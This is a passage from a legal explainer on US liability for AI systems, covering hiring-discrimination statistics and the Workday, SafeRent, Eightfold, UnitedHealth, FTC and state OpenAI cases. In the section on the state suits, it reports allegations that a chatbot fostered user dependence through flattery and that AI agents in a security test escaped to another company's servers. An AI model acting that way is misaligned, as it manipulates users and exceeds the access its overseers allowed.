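In two 1977 cases, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between the expected and observed numbers makes chance an unlikely explanation. Many courts now treat about two standard deviations as the threshold.

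Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 60 per cent of one and 49 per cent of the other. The ratio is 0.49 ÷ 0.60, or 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. The overall selection rate is 54.5 per cent, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' rates is about 2.2 percentage points. The 11-point gap is therefore about 4.9 standard deviations. If the groups had equal chances of selection, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million.

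A small employer might select 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from the other. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is only about 1.3 standard deviations. An exact calculation, which suits small samples better, gives about a one-in-three probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large. If the employer had rejected two more applicants from the first group, the ratio would have been 0.80, which passes.

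The table adds the parcel company's two tests, and then shows the second with the same rates but ten times as many applications.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 49%, 1,000 applicants each | 0.82 | Passes | 4.9 |
| 12 of 20 and 8 of 20 | 0.67 | Fails | 1.3 |
| Parcel company, 3 March: 40% of 1,200 and 25% of 800 | 0.63 | Fails | 6.9 |
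| Parcel company, 20 March: 39% of 1,200 and 36% of 800 | 0.92 | Passes | 1.4 |
| The same rates, with 12,000 and 8,000 applications | 0.92 | Passes | 4.3 |

The last two rows show the weakness of significance tests, which is that almost any gap is statistically significant with enough applicants. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), roughly 99 per cent of Black police officers and nearly all white officers had passed a drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was close to 1, but the difference was statistically significant over thousands of tests. The federal appeals court in Boston held that this was enough to prove unequal effect and declined to require that the gap also be large. Other courts have given more weight to the size of the gap, so a careful audit reports both the ratio and the statistical significance.

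Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can amount to adverse impact, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. The four-fifths rule is therefore a rough screen for deciding what to investigate, not a safe harbour (a rule that shields an organisation that has taken specified steps). A vendor's assurance that its tool "passes" gives the deployer little protection.

An audit also has to examine the stage where the AI tool operates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend a discriminatory test by showing that its final promotions were balanced. A deployer that uses AI to screen applicants but audits only its final hires could miss a gap at the screening stage.

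Not keeping figures is a poor way to avoid this evidence. *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), a note from the law firm CDF Labor Law, warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the data. It also notes that a judge in the Workday case said even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence.

### Business necessity

To prove business necessity, the deployer needs a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. Selection rates don't measure this. The statute requires the practice to relate to "the position in question", so a vendor's study of office clerks is weak support for using its tool on warehouse staff.

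A high accuracy figure can also mislead, because a model trained on recruiters' past choices may be accurate only at repeating them. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce existing bias. Workday disputes this. A deployer facing the same allegation would want evidence that its tool predicts something the deployer can justify selecting for, such as safe driving or staying in the job for a year.

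### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Plaintiffs once found less discriminatory alternatives hard to identify, because designing a new employment test took time and money. Machine learning has made them easier to find. Developers can train a model several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and get models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. Some of these models may have a smaller gap in selection rates between groups.

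*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues, argues that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model in hiring, lending or housing, because companies have the data and the model and plaintiffs usually have neither. Courts have not adopted such a general duty, and plaintiffs must still prove an alternative under Title VII.

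Suppose the employer with selection rates of 60 and 49 per cent asks its data team to retrain the model. One new version selects 58 and 54 per cent, a ratio of 0.93. It correctly predicts who will stay for a year in 70.5 per cent of cases, against 71 per cent for the original. The employer tested both on 2,000 past hires, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the employer keeps the original model because it is more accurate, the plaintiff can use the records of the retraining as evidence that an alternative existed and worked, and as proof that the employer rejected it over a difference that may not exist.

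The same record could help the employer if the new version had a serious flaw, such as widening the gap between men and women or failing on new data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, explains that the second problem is difficult because a model that looks fairer on the data used to find it may not be fairer for future applicants. The paper therefore concludes that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

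How long a search must continue is also unsettled. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Chris Hays and colleagues propose a method for deciding when to stop. It retrains a model repeatedly and calculates a probable upper limit on the gains from further retraining. A company could show this calculation to a court as evidence of a good-faith search. They tested the method on credit, employment and housing data. Its guarantee covers only the kind of retraining the company tried, so a plaintiff could still propose different inputs, or a structured interview instead of a score.

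The online lender Upstart has already had such a dispute outside court. It agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm identified a version of the model that would have reduced the disadvantage for Black applicants, but Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy. The firm's 2024 final report described an impasse over how much loss was acceptable. A deployer can reduce this problem by deciding how much accuracy it would give up, and why, before it sees the results.

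A deployer that never searches for a less discriminatory alternative creates no record of having rejected one. The statute requires a refusal, and the deployer can argue that it refused nothing because nobody had offered it an alternative. But the plaintiff's expert may find one during the lawsuit. The deployer then has no earlier evidence that it considered that alternative or had a reason to reject it, and any explanation will look like one its lawyers prepared for trial. On balance, searching and recording the reasons for its decisions seems safer, provided the deployer is willing to adopt what it finds.

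Some opponents consider the search for a fairer model unlawful because the company compares models by their results for different racial groups. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), replies that designing a fairer model does not necessarily treat anyone worse because of race, and that no applicant is entitled to the results of a particular flawed model. The objection is stronger under *Ricci* once applicants have taken a test and are relying on the results.

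Deployers that buy a tool usually cannot retrain it, but they can ask the vendor for other versions, remove an input, lower a cut-off for everyone or switch the feature off. Their records should cover those choices.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Mobley's lawsuit has gone further than any other in applying these rules to AI hiring tools. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and a graduate of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. He alleges that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1.50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

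He filed the suit in February 2023 against Workday alone. Workday argued that it only supplied software, and that federal employment laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC argued that Workday functioned as an employment agency.

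Lin rejected that theory in July 2024 because Mobley had found the jobs himself, but she accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin reasoned that it made no difference that software did the work, because otherwise employers could escape discrimination law by handing decisions to outside tools.

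Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule. Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer unaware of the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for it without agent liability.

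The employers remain responsible for their own hiring. The ruling adds a second possible defendant, but the court decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

### The age collective and the California ruling

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The proposed group was applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday had denied "employment recommendations" since September 2020. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) counts applicants as denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was less than a recommendation to hire, and that result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

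Workday objected that it made no recommendations. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also objected to the possible size of the group, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

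The standard at this stage was low because meeting it only allowed the plaintiffs to notify others. Applicants did not have to show they were qualified for each job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. In July 2025 Lin added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, to the case, and in December she approved a notice plan, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

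Workday also argued that the federal age statute lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Her ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so the warehouse applicant's federal age claim may depend on where she lives.

The March ruling sent the claims under California's discrimination law back for amendment because the plaintiffs had not connected applicants in other states to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there, and on 22 June Lin held that this was enough. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend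 on its customers' liability. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.

The judge also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. She dismissed, for procedural reasons, a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants.

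### Who decided, and whom the tool scored

The evidence now matters more than the allegations. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify classes for their discrimination claims. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers.

Workday replied on 10 November, opposing the classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

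Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, and customers switch on and configure the features, so the company argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. The plaintiffs answer that a score can disadvantage people even if a recruiter makes the final choice, and that every member of the group faced the same kind of scoring. Lin accepted this argument in 2025, but she only had to decide whether it was plausible. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* made class actions over managers' discretion harder, but it also recognised that a biased test given to every applicant can justify a class action. Much will depend on whether the evidence shows one scoring system or hundreds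 of local arrangements.

Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those who opted in. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a rejection e-mail cannot show that the tool scored the applicant. It is much weaker evidence that the tools are fair, because most applications fail at any employer, and both groups of employers would produce similar stories whether or not the tools were biased. Comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off would be a better test of bias.

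Nobody appears to have made that comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because she found that Workday did not control it. She also held that privilege protected Workday's own bias-testing data. CDF Labor Law warns employers that they may have to produce applicant data under subpoena instead.

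Workday's defence could prove costly for its customers. If recruiters made the decisions and employers chose the settings, the natural defendants are the employers.

### Employers and landlords' screening tools in court

In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued an employer directly, filing a proposed class action in Michigan against Sirius XM, a radio company that screened applicants with software from the vendor iCIMS. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025) reports that he applied for about 150 jobs and the company rejected him for all but one. According to Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, the complaint alleges that the software scored applicants on information that can stand in for race, such as schools and home zip codes. Harper claims both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

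Sirius XM asked the court to rule in its favour on the written pleadings and filed its final brief on that request in March 2026, according to PacerMonitor. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) described the case as still pending in August. Harper does not need the vendor-as-agent theory, because Sirius XM is the employer. The company also presumably has records of its own applicants, so he may be able to obtain selection rates more easily than Mobley can. He still has to show that the software caused the unequal result, rather than a recruiter or a lack of qualifications.

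The clearest change in a vendor's practice so far came from a housing case. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, was refused a flat because of a low score from SafeRent, which screens tenants for landlords. She and other plaintiffs alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. In 2023 a federal judge let the main discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed, even though landlords made the final decisions.

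SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, without admitting fault, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score. The settlement sets no precedent on disparate impact, but the plaintiffs' argument about vouchers shows that a less discriminatory alternative can be simple enough to identify without retraining a model. A score meant to predict unpaid rent should account for the rent that vouchers cover.

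### The credit-reporting theory in *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Some applicants have brought claims that do not require group statistics. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring-software vendor, in a California court under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, scores them from zero to five on how well they match a job, and gives employers the results without the applicants' knowledge.

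The federal Act covers reports used for hiring as well as credit. A company that assembles or evaluates information about people for employers may be a consumer reporting agency, and its reports may be consumer reports. If so, applicants have a right to see the report and dispute errors. An employer must tell the applicant and get permission before obtaining a report. It must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

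Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates shared or its customers provided. Its strongest argument may be that software processing the job applications an employer receives is the employer's tool, not an outside report. The plaintiffs' case is stronger if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere, as they allege.

The theory would matter to deployers even though the suit names only the vendor. An employer that wilfully used such reports without the required notices could owe each applicant $100 to $1,000, a total of $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 applicants, plus possible punitive damages. A bias audit that found no problems would not be a defence. Applicants who received their reports could also learn that a score existed, which many of the people in *Mobley* are struggling to prove.

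### Executive Order 14281 and the claims that remain

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review their pending cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools, which it later deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close all disparate impact investigations.

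Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged that instruction. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and so disadvantaged women. A federal judge dismissed her suit against the EEOC in November 2025, holding that she had no standing to demand an investigation. He suggested she could sue Amazon instead.

That remains possible because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, and a worker who files a charge with the EEOC can sue once the agency issues a right-to-sue notice. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts fewer federal cases and more claims by state agencies and private groups.

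Private suits do not fully replace EEOC enforcement. The EEOC can seek relief for many workers without class certification, and it can see an employer's selection rates before discovery. Federal withdrawal therefore makes the certification hearing in *Mobley* more important.

State officials can do some of what the EEOC has stopped doing, using state laws that the order leaves in force. Some states also have their own rules on anti-bias testing. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that its automated lending models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test the models for disparate impact. Earnest denied wrongdoing, but agreed to test regularly and report its compliance to the state.

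## Broken promises, safety claims and unfair practices

Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest partly under a consumer protection law, which let the state act without showing that anyone had been physically injured. Claims for breach of contract and misrepresentation do not require physical injury either. In all three kinds of claim, the plaintiff usually compares what the organisation told people with its own records. The claims differ mainly in what the organisation must have known and whether anyone must have relied on what it said.

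| Claim | What the company must have known | Must someone have relied on the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Nothing | No, a binding promise is enough |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Nothing, but it must have been careless about the truth | Yes |
| Fraud | That the statement was false, or it must have been reckless about the truth | Yes |
| Deceptive practice, in a government suit | Usually nothing, though some states require knowledge for penalties | Usually not |
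| Securities fraud | That the statement was misleading, or it must have been reckless | Yes, but courts often presume it for publicly traded shares |

### Breach of contract and *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

A company can breach a contract even if it was careful. Suppose the pharmacy sells a subscription whose terms promise that a pharmacist will review every chatbot answer the software flags as risky. If the log records 1,000 flagged answers and pharmacist reviews of only 310, it is proof of the breach. Subscribers could argue that they paid for a service they did not get, even if all 1,000 answers were correct. The pharmacy's other terms might protect it by capping damages or requiring arbitration. Courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

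The leading AI case of this kind is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which families of Medicare Advantage patients filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, needed nursing home care after breaking his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company relied on nH Predict, a tool that estimates a patient's length of stay from the records of earlier patients, and pressed employees to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction.

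In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed two claims to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to perform a contract in good faith. He dismissed the others, including unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, because federal Medicare law displaces them. The two contract claims survived because the court would only have to check whether UnitedHealth had followed its own documents, which described "clinical services staff" and "physicians" as making coverage decisions. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing, because they alleged that it was futile and that delay could cause irreparable harm.

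The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate, although some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal. A reversal can also result from new medical evidence. High reversal rates are common among Medicare Advantage insurers, which overturned about 82 per cent of appealed prior authorisation denials in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate better by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

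The contract claim depends less on the error rate than on who made the decisions. If the documents promised a physician's decision and the model in effect made it, UnitedHealth broke the promise even where the denial was medically correct, though the patient might then have lost little. The most useful records would show how long physicians spent on each case and how often they departed from the prediction. In a similar case against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs rely on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim denied through an automated process.

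UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In September 2025 a magistrate judge refused the company's request to split discovery into stages. In March 2026, with the case still in discovery, she ordered the company to produce more documents about the tool and its use.

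### Misrepresentation and half-truths

Someone with no contract can still sue over a false statement they relied on. Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Fraud is harder to prove because it requires that the organisation knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but a test report that predates the statement may prove this.

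An accurate statement can still mislead. Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot on 2,000 questions. It answers 1,881 of 1,900 questions about prices, refills and opening hours correctly, but only 79 of 100 questions about drug interactions. The pharmacy then advertises the chatbot as a "98 per cent accurate" health assistant. The figure is correct, because the chatbot answered 1,960 of the 2,000 questions correctly. But a customer deciding whether to trust it about warfarin would want to know that it got about one in five interaction questions wrong.

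Courts generally excuse vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable person relies on it. "A smarter way to manage your health" would probably count as puffery, but a percentage or a statement that pharmacists had tested the chatbot would not.

### Deceptive and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove the company intended to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises its AI as accurate without testing it can therefore break the law even if the system turns out to be accurate.

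Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 per cent accurate on general text, because its developers had trained it on academic writing. Under a 2025 order, Workado may make such claims only if it has reliable evidence for them at the time.

A deployer that repeats a vendor's figure takes on some of the same risk. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. A hospital that had copied the rate onto its own website would have had to defend it, perhaps without knowing how Pieces had counted errors.

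Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban, but every state has a similar law, and many let consumers sue as well. The Texas attorney general reads that state's law especially broadly. According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), the state claims the power to pursue a deceptive practice whether or not any consumer relied on it or suffered harm. On that reading, the state could pursue a company whose practice departs from what it said on an old or obscure web page. Courts may read the law more narrowly, but a company under investigation has to plan for the attorney general's reading.

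A practice can be unfair even if the company made no statement about it. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Regulators have brought unfairness claims against companies that never examined their systems.

### When the failure to assess is itself the violation

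Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the system reported a match, employees might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC's December 2023 complaint alleged thousands of false matches. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one false match. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores across the country.

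A simple check would have shown that some of the alerts were wrong, because nobody could have visited that many stores in five days. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked false matches afterwards, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot it had ended more than three years earlier.

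The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The order also required it to assess any other automated biometric system in writing before using it, and at least once a year afterwards. These assessments had to include accuracy tests that took account of race, sex and age. If the company could not control the risks, it had to switch the system off.

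The order is detailed for a legal reason. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. The case shows the main weakness of treating a failure to test as unfair, which is that few rules specify in advance how much testing is enough. Rite Aid is an easier case because the company allegedly did almost no testing.

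The FTC has taken a narrower approach to AI since then. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. But the same leadership finalised the Workado order, so the agency still pursues specific false claims. In October 2026 it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the demands covered safety incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, which would let the agency compare the companies' records with their advertising. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so its order now matters mainly as a model for other cases.

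In the Earnest settlement, Massachusetts applied similar reasoning to lending. One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The state treated Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact as a breach of consumer protection law as well as a fair lending problem. Earnest had to carry out regular testing, report to the state, and set up a governance system with written policies, risk assessments and internal controls.

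Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled that failing to assess a system is an unfair practice. Regulators have still shown how they would argue that it is. They don't need an injured plaintiff, and their case is stronger if the organisation has no records of an assessment.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the primary charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The table compares some of the disputed statements and other signs of safety with the states' evidence or allegations.

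| What OpenAI told the public | What the states set against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe | Conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions |
| The app is suitable from age 12 or 13 | Alleged harm to children, and safeguards that users can easily get around |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable | Dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice |
| OpenAI would give safety research a larger share of its computing power | The company allegedly did not do so |

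The promise about computing power should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI's records would show how much each team used. The claim that the chatbot is "safe" is harder to disprove, because OpenAI could argue that nobody takes the word to mean free of all risk. The states would answer that parents reasonably take it to mean that a chatbot will not help a child plan suicide.

Arizona adds a claim of deception by omission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the state alleges that OpenAI concealed how it used flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent. Arizona also disputes OpenAI's statements about human oversight and alleges that the company hid the risk of AI agents escaping from its test environments. Several of the suits cite an incident in July, when agents running a security test gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The states learned much of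 this from OpenAI's own disclosures, which makes concealment harder to prove. They could still show that OpenAI knew of the risk earlier if its internal test records predate its public reassurances.

So far, the suits cite few such records. They draw on chat logs and on whistleblowers who said that OpenAI knew of dangers and rushed its testing. Florida, which sued first, in June 2026, does quote internal documents. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that one, from 2017, discusses whether to "just flip to a for-profit". That may help show the company's motives, but not what it later knew about ChatGPT's safety. New York may obtain more useful material. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York is leading a separate investigation with California and has subpoenaed OpenAI's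 internal policies for its models.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has also used a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against the company. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that she quoted him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. The remark might persuade a jury that OpenAI was indifferent to harm, but it is awkward as proof of deception because Altman was publicly admitting that the technology does harm.

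Texas filed its own suit on 23 October against OpenAI and Altman. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the petition's allegation that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". The state also objects that ChatGPT presents itself as having human emotions, and relies on a separate Texas law on children's online safety. It alleges that the free version does not check ages and that the paid version collects users' ages without verifying them.

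Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It also asks the court to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Texas wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require a court-approved evaluator to clear every new model before Texans can use it. Judges often order companies to stop making false claims, but orders that restrict research or releases would be much harder to justify on the basis of misleading statements alone. Some of the suits also include other claims, such as unfairness, negligence or public nuisance, which might support broader orders.

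OpenAI answered the eight suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), also said that "no system can be perfect" and called for industry-wide policies. The safeguards help its defence against the unfairness claims, but for the deception claims it matters more whether, and how prominently, OpenAI had told parents that the safeguards could fail. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Texas suit. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, was funding the attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. OpenAI may raise this in public, but it does not affect whether the company's statements were true.

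All these suits are at an early stage. OpenAI both builds the model and runs the chatbot, so it has many more records than a typical deployer. A bank that advertises its loan model as "fair and human-reviewed" could face the same kind of claim, with its own audit and review logs as evidence.

### Claims by investors

Investors can sue when a company misleads them about its AI and the share price falls once the truth comes out. Under the main federal rule, they must prove that the misleading statement was important and that the company made it intentionally or recklessly. An internal report that contradicts what executives told the market is therefore valuable evidence.

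The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can act without waiting for such a loss. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A log of those interventions would disprove the claim.

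Statements of opinion can also mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a share offering, the Supreme Court said that investors may expect an opinion to rest on some reasonable inquiry. A company that writes "we believe our hiring tool is unbiased" may therefore imply that it has checked for bias.

### Publishing a summary of test results

A summary of tests is safest when it gives the unfavourable results and the limits of the tests along with the headline figure. The pharmacy could publish this: "In May we tested version 4.2 on 2,000 questions in English. It answered 98 per cent correctly, but only 79 of 100 questions about drug interactions. Ask a pharmacist before combining medicines." A customer would find it hard to argue that this was misleading. But the summary would not protect the pharmacy from a negligence claim, because it also proves that the pharmacy knew of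 the weakness.

An organisation that publishes nothing avoids half-truths, and in *Macquarie* (2024) the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements. Consumer protection law is stricter, as Arizona's claim of deception by omission suggests. A pharmacy that invites questions about medicines arguably implies, even without saying so, that its chatbot can answer them safely.

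A summary also goes out of date. If the vendor replaces version 4.2 in July, the pharmacy needs to test the new version or state that the figures describe the old one. Someone who knows the test results should also check advertisements and sales scripts, where "98 per cent in a May test" can easily turn into "98 per cent accurate". Before the pharmacy publishes anything, its lawyers will want to consider whether publication waives privilege over the full report.

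## Which assessment records reach the other side: discovery and privilege

In a US lawsuit, the other side can obtain most of a deployer's assessment records unless a privilege protects them. The judge decides later, under separate rules of evidence, what the jury may see.

### The duty to preserve records

In federal court, a company must start preserving evidence when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, often months before anyone files one. A letter from the rejected warehouse applicant's lawyer would start the duty for the parcel company. One angry e-mail probably would not, but twenty complaints about age in a month might. Once the duty starts, the company should tell staff in writing to stop deleting relevant material, and should switch off automatic deletion. Even without a dispute, an EEOC regulation requires private employers to keep job applications and other hiring records for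 a year. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the matter ends.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the sanctions for losing electronic data. They depend on how the company lost the data, whether the loss hurt the other side, and what the company intended.

| What happened to the data | What the judge may do under the rule |
|---|---|
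| The company took reasonable steps but lost the data anyway | Nothing |
| The company was careless, but a replacement exists elsewhere | Nothing, once the other side can get the replacement |
| The company was careless, nothing can replace the data, and the loss hurts the other side's case | Take steps to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The company meant to keep the data from the other side | Tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company |

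Carelessness alone therefore does not justify telling a federal jury to assume that missing logs were unfavourable to the party that lost them, though some state courts are stricter. Intent is difficult to prove, but a deletion the day after a lawyer's letter is strong evidence of it. The crash data that Tesla could not find in *Benavides* fall near the second row, because the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car.

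### Logs, prompts and retired models

Unlike an old e-mail, a chatbot's answer can be understood only alongside the rest of the conversation and the model version, instructions, settings and data sources that produced it.

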